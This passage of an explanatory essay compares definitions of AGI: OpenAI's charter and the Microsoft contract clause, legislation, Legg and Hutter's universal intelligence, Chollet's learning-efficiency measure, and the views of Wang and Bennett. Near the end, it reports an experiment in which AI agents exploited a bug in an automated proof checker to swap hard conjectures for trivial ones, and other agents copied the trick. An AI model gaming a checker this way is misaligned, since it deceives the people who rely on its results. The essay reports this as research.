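OpenAI has also used other wordings. Its web page *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". In an April court filing, OpenAI (2025) called it artificial intelligence "with the ability to outperform humans". Neither description mentions work. Fortune (2025) paraphrases the company's definition as a system that does most economically valuable *cognitive* tasks at least as well as a human. That version leaves out physical work, such as the roofer's helper's, and lets a system qualify by matching people. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the company was putting less emphasis on AGI by April 2026, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, published new principles.

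The charter's definition of AGI affects when one of OpenAI's commitments applies. OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. It gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger, and estimating that chance requires deciding what would count as success.

### Problems with using work as the measure

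The set of valuable jobs changes as machines take them over. Suppose an economy has 100 equally valuable kinds of work and AI outperforms people at 60 of them, which is enough to meet the charter's definition. The people who did that work then move into 60 new kinds of work, which they do better than AI. AI now outperforms people at 60 kinds of work out of 160, or 37.5 percent, and no longer qualifies, though it has lost no ability. If competition also makes the automated work almost free, that work loses most of its economic value and the percentage falls further.

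Machines can also take over a job without doing what the worker did. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, writing for the OECD, observes that a new technology often transforms the whole process it enters. Automatic telephone exchanges, for example, replaced operators even though they could not understand speech. This is a reason not to treat automation as a sign of human-like ability. Davis also concludes that measuring a machine's human-level abilities may be irrelevant to predicting how useful it will be.

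A supporter of the work standard can deal with the first problem by fixing the list of jobs at some date, such as 2018. The charter does not set a date, but reading it this way would be reasonable. After a few decades, the list would test machines on jobs that nobody wanted done, but that may not matter much if a system only has to cross the threshold once.

Another objection is that pay is a poor guide to difficulty. Wages depend on how many people can do a job as well as on how hard it is. Cleaning hotel rooms pays little because nearly anyone can learn to do it, but a robot cleaner would have to recognize and handle hundreds of different objects in rooms that guests have left in different states. People were once paid to do arithmetic, which turned out to be among the easiest things to automate. Weighting work by its economic value therefore gives little credit for some of the hardest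 problems in robotics. This is acceptable in a definition used to forecast AI's effect on the economy, where pay is what matters, but it is a much more serious problem in one meant to measure intelligence.

The usual reading of "economically valuable" excludes unpaid work, so cooking dinner counts when a restaurant cook does it but not when a parent makes the same dish at home. Economists can put a price on housework and child care by asking what a paid replacement would charge, and a definition could include those estimates. The charter's wording covers physical work, but people often leave it out when they restate the definition, as in the version with "cognitive" tasks.

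### The clause in the Microsoft agreement

In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, which announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Microsoft's commercial rights to new technology would end once OpenAI reached AGI, so for several years a great deal of money depended on what AGI meant.

The contract became public only in 2026, as an exhibit in OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the contract used the charter's definition of AGI, with "systems" changed to "a system". The change may be only grammatical, but lawyers could have argued over it, since a collection of specialized programs might satisfy the charter's wording but not the contract's.

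OpenAI's board was to decide when the company had reached AGI, according to Musk's complaint, which HackerNoon reposted. OpenAI could benefit from either decision, since declaring AGI early could free it from the licence and waiting could keep a partner whose money it needed. Fortune reports that Microsoft worried about an early declaration. Musk complained that the board's failure to declare AGI was leaving Microsoft with access it should not have.

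A later agreement, from 2023, added a financial threshold. The Information, a technology news site, reported in December 2024 on documents that OpenAI had given to investors, and Willison (2026) quotes the key passage in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. Under the agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this threshold as an addition to the work test, so a system apparently had to pass both.

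The $100 billion threshold for AGI came from a limit on investors' returns and had nothing to do with intelligence. If the investors had agreed to a limit half as high, the threshold under the same clause would have been $50 billion.

By 2025, the two companies were openly disputing the clause. Some Microsoft executives had always thought it "arbitrary and unenforceable", according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed by Futurism. OpenAI executives had reportedly discussed declaring AGI on the basis of a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer. That would have been hard to defend under the charter, which requires AGI to outperform humans in most occupations, not only programming. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, dismissed self-declared AGI milestones as "nonsensical benchmark hacking" on a podcast, as quoted in Slashdot's *What is AGI?*.

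In October, OpenAI (2025) announced in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* that an independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration of AGI it made. The panel's verdict would also matter less than before, because Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 even after AGI. Verification would still end OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft. It would also end Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods, unless those had already expired in 2030.

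The panel was a limited improvement on letting OpenAI's board decide alone. OpenAI did not announce who would choose the experts or what evidence they would need. The panel could block a premature declaration by OpenAI, but as OpenAI described the terms, it could not find that AGI existed unless OpenAI had declared it first.

In February 2026 OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft stated jointly that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding on it had not changed. Two months later they amended the agreement again. Under the terms OpenAI (2026) published on April 27, Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The revenue share continues through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". OpenAI did not mention AGI in this announcement. Willison infers from the quoted phrase that the AGI clause is gone, and The Decoder reports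 the same. They are very probably right, since the licence and the payments now end on fixed dates whatever OpenAI builds.

Musk's lawsuit did not produce a legal definition either. He alleged that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission, which includes AGI, but the judge told jurors that "this isn't a technical case", The Information reports. In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

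### When a profit test and a task test disagree

A profit threshold is useful in a contract because accountants can check it. Deciding whether a system outperforms humans at most work would require a huge number of trials, and the parties could dispute every one. But a system can reach the profit threshold without outperforming humans at most work, or outperform them and still fall short of the threshold.

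OpenAI's finances show that a company's profit can be a poor guide to the capability of its models. When The Information reported the profit threshold in December 2024, The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI would likely take many years to reach it, because the company was operating at a loss and did not expect its first annual profit until 2029. These losses are a very weak measure of what its models can do, because they depend on how much the company spends on computing and research and on what it can charge.

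If OpenAI built a system that did every job better than any person, and three competitors released equally good ones the same month, competition would push prices towards the cost of running the systems. OpenAI might then never make $100 billion, so its system could pass the charter's test but fail the profit test.

Conversely, a company could make $100 billion in profit without advanced AI. If a billion people used a pleasant but mediocre assistant, and its maker earned a profit of $10 a month from each of them, it would make $120 billion a year. Google's search engine has earned its owner far more than $100 billion over the years, although it cannot do most people's jobs.

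The reported clause referred to the *ability* to generate profits, so OpenAI might not have had to earn the money first. It could have argued that its $852 billion valuation, reported by OPB, showed that investors expected well over $100 billion in profits. But investors are also paying for models that OpenAI has not built yet, so the valuation is poor evidence about any existing system. This reading would also have given up the test's main advantage, because accountants can check past profits but not forecasts.

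### AGI in legislation

S. 2604, a US Senate bill introduced in July 2025 that is not law, proposed a Pentagon steering committee on AGI. LegisTrack's summary of the bill as introduced defines AGI as AI systems "with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". This is closer to the definitions based on a human mind than to OpenAI's charter, because it requires no autonomy or economic value and a system could qualify by matching people rather than outperforming them. The word "potential" also makes the definition looser, since a system might count before it could do any of these tasks.

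Congress created such a committee in the annual defence act it passed in December 2025. Section 1535 requires senior defence officials to assess where AI is heading, analyse the risks and what adversaries are doing, and report to Congress by January 31, 2027, according to AGORA's summary, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535*. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) reports that the act's compromise text referred to systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence".

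A vague term does little harm here, because officials can plan for AGI without deciding whether a particular system qualifies. A law that taxed, licensed or banned AGI would need a much more exact definition. Companies would have a financial interest in its wording, as OpenAI and Microsoft did in their contract's, and so would have reason to argue over what "most" means.

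## Definition by a mathematical measure that makes no reference to humans

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) proposed a formula for intelligence that does not mention people, whereas the definitions based on human minds and human work both need people as a comparison group. In principle, the formula gives a single number to anything that can pursue a goal, including a dog, a chess program or a person.

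They wanted an absolute scale because an IQ score only shows how someone compares with other people. A similar score for machines would shift whenever somebody built a better machine, and would work badly if some were many thousands of times better than others.

### From informal definitions to a formula

Legg and Hutter started from psychologists' definitions of intelligence. One describes it as "the capacity to learn or to profit by experience", another as the ability to solve new problems, and Robert Sternberg's as skill in achieving whatever a person wants in life. Legg and Hutter chose ten definitions with a similar outlook. In these, someone can succeed or fail in an environment and has to learn because it is not fully predictable. Their informal definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, summarizes what the ten share. Since they chose the ten for their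 similarity, the summary does not show that psychologists in general agree.

Other experts define intelligence by listing abilities such as reasoning, planning and abstract thought. Legg and Hutter left these out of their formula. In their view, such abilities matter because they help an agent achieve its goals, and a machine might succeed in ways that people cannot. Hendrycks and colleagues instead built their definition from a list of human abilities.

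The formula treats any task as an exchange of signals between an agent, which is the system under test, and an environment. In each round the agent picks an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up in a toss of two 50-cent coins. The player keeps the coins if the guess is right and gets nothing otherwise. With fair coins, the best strategy is always to guess one head. If the coins are heavily biased, a different guess may be better, and a good player will notice and switch.

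The reward takes the place of instructions. A tester can explain a task to a person but has to teach it to a dog with treats, and a machine may not understand language either. An agent in this framework always has the same formal goal, to collect as much reward as possible. The environment determines what earns the reward, such as winning a game or solving a puzzle.

In symbols, the agent $\pi$ is a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of actions, observations and rewards. The environment $\mu$ is a similar rule for observations and rewards. The agent's value in that environment is the total reward it can expect:

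$$V_\mu^\pi = \mathbb{E}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} r_i\right) \le 1$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward in round $i$. Legg and Hutter allow only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, partly to avoid having to decide how much later rewards should count. Without this limit, suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 a round, while another explores for 80 rounds at 0.2 a round and then earns 1.0 a round. After 100 rounds the first is ahead by about 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds the second is ahead by 936 to 900. With the limit, the way each environment spreads its rewards over time determines how much later rewards count in that environment.

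Legg and Hutter then combine the values from different environments. There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have equal weight. Simpler environments get more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Intelligence tests already depend on this principle. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a complicated polynomial also fits the four numbers and gives 58.

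Legg and Hutter measure simplicity using Kolmogorov complexity, $K$, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it in a loop, while a long random string has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string can print it. The length also depends on which computer runs the program. They call this computer the reference machine, and it has to be universal, meaning that it can run any other computer's programs, given a suitable translation.

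Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so the agent's universal intelligence is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

where $E$ contains every environment that a computer could simulate and that respects the limit on rewards. The unequal weights also mean that the no-free-lunch theorem, which assumes that all problems count equally, does not apply.

For a small example, suppose there are only three environments.

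| Environment | Complexity in bits | Weight | Agent A's value | Agent B's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Second | 3 | 0.125 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Third | 5 | 0.03125 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The scores are

$$\Upsilon(A) = 0.25 \times 0.9 + 0.125 \times 0.2 + 0.03125 \times 0.1 \approx 0.253$$

$$\Upsilon(B) = 0.25 \times 0.3 + 0.125 \times 0.9 + 0.03125 \times 0.9 \approx 0.216$$

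Agent A scores higher because the simplest environment has more weight than the other two combined. B does far better in those two and would lead by 0.7 to 0.4 on an unweighted average.

### Deep Blue, a human and AIXI

Legg and Hutter could not calculate real scores, but they could work out how some agents would rank. Deep Blue would score very low because it can only play chess, which is just one environment with a small weight. A very basic learning program would score higher, such as one that keeps a table of which action has brought the best rewards after each observation and usually repeats that action.

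Agents with more memory or foresight rank even higher. In one environment, an agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward or climb it for no reward. Sliding down then gives a reward 16 times as large as resting would have given in that round. An agent that considers only the next reward climbs only by accident, while one that looks two rounds ahead climbs whenever it can.

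Legg and Hutter were unsure where a human would rank on their measure. People should do well in very simple environments, but much of the brain is adapted to information from human senses, and most computable environments look nothing like the world those senses evolved in. Legg and Hutter suggest that a person's score might not be very high compared with those of some learning algorithms. This is surprising for a measure derived from definitions of human intelligence. It also means that a system can have high universal intelligence without being good at the things people do.

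AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, has the highest possible score. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about the one it is in, and initially gives each the weight $2^{-K}$. After every observation, it updates these weights, considers all possible futures, and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. A program written for one game may beat AIXI at that game, but no agent has a higher weighted average. AIXI's top score is not independent evidence that AIXI or the measure is right, because Legg and Hutter derived the measure from the equations for AIXI.

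### Dependence on the reference machine

The main objection is that the scores depend on the reference machine. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) gives the example of a machine that works like Lisp, a programming language built around lists. Environments that are easy to describe with lists would have short programs on this machine and therefore more weight.

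A different machine could swap the complexities of the first two environments in the example, so that the first has 3 bits and the second has 2. The scores become

$$\Upsilon(A) = 0.125 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.2 + 0.03125 \times 0.1 \approx 0.166$$

$$\Upsilon(B) = 0.125 \times 0.3 + 0.25 \times 0.9 + 0.03125 \times 0.9 \approx 0.291$$

B now leads by a wide margin, though neither agent has changed.

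The usual defence of Kolmogorov complexity is that the choice of machine makes only a limited difference. Any universal machine can run another's programs using a translator, so switching machines changes a string's complexity by at most the translator's length. This is good enough for prediction. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that an ideal predictor of a computable sequence makes a limited number of mistakes, and that changing the machine alters this limit only by a constant.

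Switching reference machines changes an environment's complexity by at most the length of a program that translates between them, but that limit is not good enough for universal intelligence. Complexity is an exponent in the formula, so a translator of only 10 bits could change an environment's weight by a factor of up to 1,024. Acting adds another problem, because an agent never finds out what would have followed from the actions it did not take, whereas a predictor sees the right answer every time.

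*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) used this second problem to show how badly AIXI can behave. The paper constructed a universal machine that gives a very high weight to environments in which an agent that departs from a chosen policy goes to "hell", where the reward is zero forever. As long as the agent follows the policy, such an environment looks exactly like an ordinary one, so the agent never gets evidence that the threat is empty.

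Suppose the threshold is 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1. AIXI will then follow the policy as long as it expects to earn more than 0.01 by doing so, because it expects less than that from any other action. If the policy is to predict a string of bits and get only every third one right, AIXI will follow it and do worse than if it had guessed by flipping a coin.

Leike and Hutter call the measure "entirely subjective" because its scores depend on the choice of reference machine. They concluded that whichever reference machine is used for scoring, a version of AIXI built with a different machine will score close to the minimum. They also concluded that any policy a computer can follow, even doing nothing, scores close to the maximum under some reference machine.

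A defender can reply that these machines are contrived, and that sensible ones would rank agents similarly. Legg and Hutter had already conceded that changing the machine could reorder agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple. Leike and Hutter agree that their own machines should count as unnatural. However, nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, but the calculation has no stable solution.

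Another proposal is to accept only machines with short translators to and from a trusted machine, but someone still has to choose the trusted machine. The rule might also fail to exclude machines like Leike and Hutter's. With the threshold at 0.01, their machine needs at most 7 extra bits to run an ordinary machine's programs. The translator in the other direction is longer, but it need not be very long if the policy is as simple as doing nothing.

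The objection shows that the formula depends on human judgement, not that it is useless. Once researchers agree on a universal machine, every agent has a definite score. Choosing the machine amounts to deciding which tasks matter most, as Hendrycks and colleagues did when they chose ten abilities and weighted them equally. Readers can easily see and dispute those choices, but few people could tell from a universal machine's design which tasks it gives the most weight.

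### Attempts to calculate the score

Even with an agreed machine, nobody can calculate the score exactly. Finding the shortest program for something requires trying all the shorter ones, and no general method can identify which of those never stop. AIXI is even harder to compute. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* that no program can produce a series of guesses that is certain to settle eventually on AIXI's actions. They also found a very slightly worse version of AIXI for which such a program exists.

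Legg and Hutter reply that a definition does not have to be a practical test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularities of any kind, although they can check for only some of them. If they defined randomness as passing a fixed set of checks, somebody could design a regular sequence that passed. This is a good defence of having an ideal, but the ideal helps compare real systems only if someone can estimate how close they come to it.

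Legg and Veness attempted such an estimate, which they called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. They generated random programs in BF, a programming language with eight symbols, and used each program as an environment. A random process produces short programs more often than long ones, so the sampling itself weighted the environments and they did not need to calculate $K$. They discarded any program that took more than 1,000 steps in a round, since it might never stop. They also ran each program twice, once with its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero.

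They tested most of the agents on 10,000 samples. With 100,000 rounds in each environment, the scores were in the order they expected. The random agent scored lowest, and the next lowest was an agent that ignored its observations and mostly repeated whichever action had brought the most reward. Three versions of a standard method called Q-learning did better, and MC-AIXI, a practical approximation to AIXI, came first. But MC-AIXI learned slowly and did not come first when there were fewer rounds.

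Legg and Veness then varied the number of symbols, the format of the observations and the time limit, and got much the same results. This is mildly reassuring, but all the machines they tested were close variants of one design. A machine modelled on Lisp would have been a harder test, and Legg and Veness describe their evidence as a single data point. They also considered a reference machine that simulated three-dimensional space and elementary physics, so that the most heavily weighted environments would resemble real ones. Such a machine would make the scores more relevant to people, but it would be much harder to build and would lose some of the neutrality that made the measure attractive.

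Other researchers have looked for practical versions too, including Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, in *Measuring universal intelligence*, who proposed an "anytime" intelligence test.

### Whether reward can represent every goal

The formula also assumes that a single number can represent success at any goal. Legg and Hutter think almost any game, problem or test fits this framework with a little imagination. They admit that rewards make some results harder to interpret, because an agent with a low score may have been unable to do the task or may never have worked out what the task was.

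In *Measuring Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems*, Gamez objects to measures based on goals and rewards, partly because machines do not have goals in the human sense. A person looking for lost keys imagines finding them and feels relieved when it happens, while a computer only increases a variable that a programmer has named "reward". This is true, but the formula needs only a number that the agent's actions can raise, so the agent does not have to feel anything.

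Gamez also argues that a system could set itself goals so easy that it could not fail. That would be a problem for some measures, but not for Legg and Hutter's formula, in which the environment, not the agent, determines what earns rewards.

A better objection is that a measure based on reward can count physical strength as intelligence. Suppose two robots devise equally good plans for moving a heavy rock 50 metres, but only one is strong enough to carry out its plan. The measure would rank the strong robot as more intelligent. Legg and Hutter's framework can avoid this if the tester treats only the robot's control program as the agent and its body as part of the environment. But a tester who can only observe the whole robot may not be able to separate the program from the body.

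Finally, a system might raise its own reward without doing anything useful. Legg and Hutter accept that their framework would be meaningless if the agent had complete control over its reward. They say a more accurate version would have a separate goal system, which would examine the state of the environment and reward the agent accordingly. They kept the goal system as part of the environment for simplicity.

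Gamez proposes measuring intelligence by how accurately a system predicts its environment, and has tried this with an agent in a maze. This measure does not require rewards, but it leaves out the ability to act on a prediction. Legg and Hutter had already objected to tests that only require predicting the next item in a sequence, arguing that success in the real world takes more than being "an insightful spectator".

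### A scale that continues past human level

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses universal intelligence to discuss what might come after human-level AI. Its 14 authors, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, include Legg and Hutter. It places three kinds of system on one continuum.

| Kind of system | Level of ability |
|---|---|
| AGI | About that of a median human on most cognitive tasks |
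| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Better than large groups of human experts at virtually everything people do |
| Universal AI | The highest possible score, which belongs to AIXI |

To make ASI more concrete, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years, using only the technology of 2010. An ASI would have to reliably outperform them in perhaps a tenth of the time. Without such a limit on technology, the experts could in theory build an ASI and let it solve the problem, so no machine could ever outperform people.

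Only the top of this scale comes from the formula, since AGI and ASI are both defined by comparison with groups of humans. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that they are not using the score literally. Nobody has measured a median human's universal intelligence, and Legg and Hutter had doubts about how well people would score, so it is risky to assume where that human belongs on the scale. The continuum is therefore more useful for thinking about progress than for measuring it. It lets Genewein and colleagues discuss the path from AGI to ASI without setting an exact threshold for either. They also expect real systems to have uneven abilities, which a single position on a line cannot show.

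AIXI is a learning method that starts with no experience, whereas a finished language model has already learned from a vast amount of text. Genewein and colleagues say that a fair comparison would either give AIXI the same training data or replace the finished model with the method used to train it. Even then, a specialized system might do better on a particular benchmark, because AIXI's advantage is guaranteed only as the range of tasks becomes very broad.

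A scale that does not stop at human level becomes more important as machines improve. Suppose one system is slightly better than every person in a sample at every task, and another is vastly better. Burnell and colleagues' percentiles would give both the same top score. Universal intelligence could in principle distinguish them, because its environments have no upper limit on complexity and its maximum is AIXI's score, not a person's.

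In practice, testers would still need a finite set of tasks. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem and regard it as unsolved. People cannot easily write or grade questions that are too hard for them, and AI systems are exhausting existing benchmarks faster and faster. Testers could have systems compete against each other or set each other problems. They could also give systems open-ended goals such as scientific progress, but useful feedback may then be rare.

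A third option is to generate tasks of steadily increasing complexity. *SuperARC*, by Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, does this with sequences of numbers whose difficulty is set by estimates of their algorithmic complexity. In one test, forecasting models had to predict the last digit of binary sequences with a hidden recursive pattern. The best model was right 70 percent of the time, and two others barely reached the 50 percent expected from guessing. These were specialized forecasting models, and the chatbots in the other tests are now old, so the results are weak evidence about current systems. The method could still keep producing harder questions without people writing them. Its main limitation is that predicting a sequence does not require an agent to explore or act.

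Automatic testing also brings back the problem of rewards. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents took part in a simulated mathematics conference and had to prove increasingly difficult conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some other agents called it cheating and tried to alert the organizers. Legg and Hutter's formula would count this exploit as success, because the bug is part of the environment that gives out the reward.

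## Definition by how fast a system learns new tasks

Legg and Hutter's formula measures how well an agent performs but ignores how much its makers built in. An agent that works out a game in a few rounds and one that starts with a finished strategy can get similar scores. Some researchers think only the first agent has shown intelligence. They define intelligence as learning or adapting, and treat a system's existing skills as a product of intelligence.

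Chollet (2019) makes the best-known case for this view in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. Developers who know a task in advance can get a system to almost any level of skill at it, either by programming in their own knowledge or by supplying practically unlimited training data. A high score then reflects the knowledge and data they supplied, and is little evidence of how the system would do on a task that nobody had prepared it for.

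### Chollet's formula

Chollet defines a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". The calculation has four ingredients.

- The scope is the set of tasks that count, together with the value the tester places on each.
- Priors are what the system knows about a task before it starts practising. Only relevant knowledge counts, so a chess program loses almost nothing by also containing recipes.
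- Experience is the relevant new information that the system receives during practice. If a slow learner needs to see something ten times, all ten count.
- Generalization difficulty is how far the real task departs from the practice. It is zero if the simplest program that does perfectly in practice also does well enough afterwards.

Chollet measures the last three using Kolmogorov complexity, as Legg and Hutter did for environments. The yardstick is the shortest program that performs the task well enough. If the system already contains the information for a fifth of that program, its priors are 0.2. The full formula is

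$$I = \underset{T}{\mathrm{Avg}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} p_C\,\frac{GD_{T,C}}{P_T + E_{T,C}}\right]$$

Here $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that counts as solving task $T$, and $\omega_T$ is the value of solving it. $C$ is a course of practice that brings the system up to that level, and $p_C$ is the probability of that course. A system that sometimes fails to learn the task scores lower, because failed courses add nothing to the sum. The fraction at the core of the formula divides generalization difficulty, $GD$, by priors plus experience, $P + E$.

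Generalization difficulty rests on the idea that the simplest rule that fits past examples may fail on new ones, which seems to contradict Occam's razor. Suppose a program learns from two labelled points on a line, one at −0.75 marked "false" and one at 0.15 marked "true". The simplest rule is that every number above zero is true and the rest are false. That rule fails if a new point at −0.1 is true. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one labels the new point correctly. Chollet concludes that preparing for an uncertain future means keeping information that was not needed for past success.

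### Three systems with the same score

Three hypothetical systems are each certain to reach a skill of 0.9 at a new card game, which has a value of 1.

| System | Skill | Priors | Experience | Generalization difficulty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Slow learner | 0.9 | 0.2 | 2.3 | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| Preprogrammed | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.045 |

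For the first two, the calculation is

$$0.9 \times \frac{0.5}{0.2 + 0.4} = 0.75 \qquad\qquad 0.9 \times \frac{0.5}{0.2 + 2.3} = 0.18$$

An ordinary benchmark would rank the three equally. By Chollet's formula, the fast learner is about four times as intelligent as the slow one on this task. The slow learner's experience exceeds 1 because the learner received much of the same information repeatedly before absorbing it. The preprogrammed system's large priors lower its score both by increasing the denominator and by leaving it little to work out, which reduces the numerator.

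Nobody can calculate these numbers for a real system, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. The result also depends on the reference machine, though probably less than universal intelligence does, because Chollet's formula uses complexity in ratios rather than as an exponent. A 10-bit translator between reference machines would change a ratio based on a 1,000-bit program by only about one percentage point, but translators can be much longer.

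Language models are harder to assess because their training text is part of what they bring to a new task, so by Chollet's definitions anything relevant in that text counts as priors. If a chatbot picks up an unfamiliar card game from a page of rules, an evaluator cannot tell from its score whether it is a very efficient learner or has read about hundreds of similar games.

Some critics question the definition itself. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the whole "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence reduces to it. For example, a brilliant diagnostician who learns new things slowly would rate poorly, though most patients would call that doctor intelligent. Chollet offers his definition as a useful basis for research and benchmarks, not as the one true definition.

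### Human innate knowledge as the reference

Humans do not appear in Chollet's formula, but he thinks anyone applying it needs them as a reference. No learner can be efficient at every conceivable task, so someone has to choose which tasks to include. The tasks that matter to people are the only ones they can currently assess meaningfully.

Chollet recommends comparing only systems with similar priors, because nobody can measure everything that a person or a machine already knows. A tester cannot remove the knowledge people are born with, but can design tasks that require no other knowledge. Chollet bases his list of this inborn knowledge on Core Knowledge, a theory from developmental psychology that infants start with some grasp of objects, agents that pursue goals, small numbers, and basic geometry. A test built on these would avoid words, arrows and pictures of cats, which people have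 to learn about. Chollet admits that psychologists have not settled the exact list.

A fair comparison would give a person and a machine the same tasks and the same target skill level, and measure which needed less experience to reach it.

The first attempt at such a test was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), later renamed ARC-AGI-1. Each of its 1,000 puzzles shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Chollet already saw a weakness in this format, because each answer is either right or wrong. He wrote that it would be better to let the test-taker experiment and to count how much feedback it needed.

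### Wang's adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources

Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, had been arguing for a related definition since the 1990s. Wang (2019), in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". *Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI* (2022) explains that this insufficiency means the system has limited memory and processing power, has to respond in real time, and must be open to tasks that nobody specified before building it. A program that sorts a list meets none of these conditions in any interesting way, since its programmer knew the task and gave it a complete method. A person starting work in an unfamiliar kitchen during the dinner rush meets all three.

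*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) points out that adaptation in this sense refers more to effort than to outcome. A system can make the best use of what it knows and still fail. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Wang, recommends giving success at tasks a slightly larger role, which would bring the definition closer to how people talk about intelligence in animals and human experts. This seems sensible, because an observer who ignores results has little evidence that a system is adapting.

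Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes a system's skill from its intelligence. If $S(t)$ is how well the system solves problems at time $t$, its intelligence is closer to $S'(t)$, the rate at which that skill changes.

| Kind of system | Skill, $S(t)$ | Rate of change, $S'(t)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional program | Constant | Zero |
| Typical machine learning | Rises, then levels off | Positive at first, then approaches zero |
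| Continuing adaptation | Keeps rising | Roughly constant |

Two translation systems might both score 80 today, though a year ago one scored 80 and the other 50. Only the second has been learning, but you can't tell that from today's scores. Wang thinks that judging people by their present skill works well enough because they start life with fairly similar abilities. This isn't true of machines, which can start at any level of ability.

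Wang acknowledges the overlap with Chollet's definition but disagrees about testing. ARC depends entirely on vision, which makes it a poor test for Wang's own reasoning program, NARS. A highly intelligent robot might have sensors and limbs quite unlike a person's, and testing it on human problems would be "totally pointless". Wang prefers to rank systems across many different tests, and the ranks would change as new systems joined the comparison.

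### Bennett's artificial scientist

In _What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?_, Michael Timothy Bennett builds on Wang's definition and adds a threshold: an AGI must adapt at least as generally as a human scientist. This "artificial scientist" would have to choose which questions to study, plan and run useful experiments, and learn what causes what. It would also need to balance exploring further against using what it had already found. This demands more than learning an assigned task quickly, because much of a scientist's work is choosing the task.

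Bennett counts a system as more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can, and some more. This avoids weighting the tasks, but it leaves many pairs of systems unranked. If one system can learn chess and carpentry and another can learn carpentry and French, neither counts as more adaptable. Bennett also wants adaptation to use little data and little energy.

Bennett objects that Chollet, like Legg and Hutter, treats intelligence as a property of software. Software acts through a body or a computer, and the world determines whether the action succeeds. The same program might catch a ball in a robot with a fast processor and miss it in one with a slow processor, so a claim about the program alone is incomplete. Bennett calls the mistake "computational dualism", after René Descartes's separation of mind and body. This is a good objection to any formula that scores a program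 in isolation, but it has less force against actual tests, because the tester has to run the software on something.

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, want to abandon generality as a goal. One of the four authors is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI. They argue that even humans are not general, and propose aiming for Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) instead. An SAI could learn to outperform humans at any task humans can do, and also learn useful tasks that humans cannot do. They propose measuring it by how fast it learns new skills.

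The practical case for this definition is that it gives testers an obvious quantity to measure, the speed of learning, whereas a definition based on performance requires them to check an ever-growing list of tasks. But testers would still have to decide which tasks to use when timing the learning.

Goldfeder and colleagues' case for specialization starts from limited resources. Spreading a fixed budget of energy and computing power over more tasks leaves less for each. Training on several tasks at once can also make a system worse at some of them when the tasks compete for the same parts of the network. The researchers cite AlphaFold, which greatly improved predictions of protein structure by concentrating on that one problem. They doubt that a machine asked to both predict protein structures and fold laundry would beat a specialist at either.

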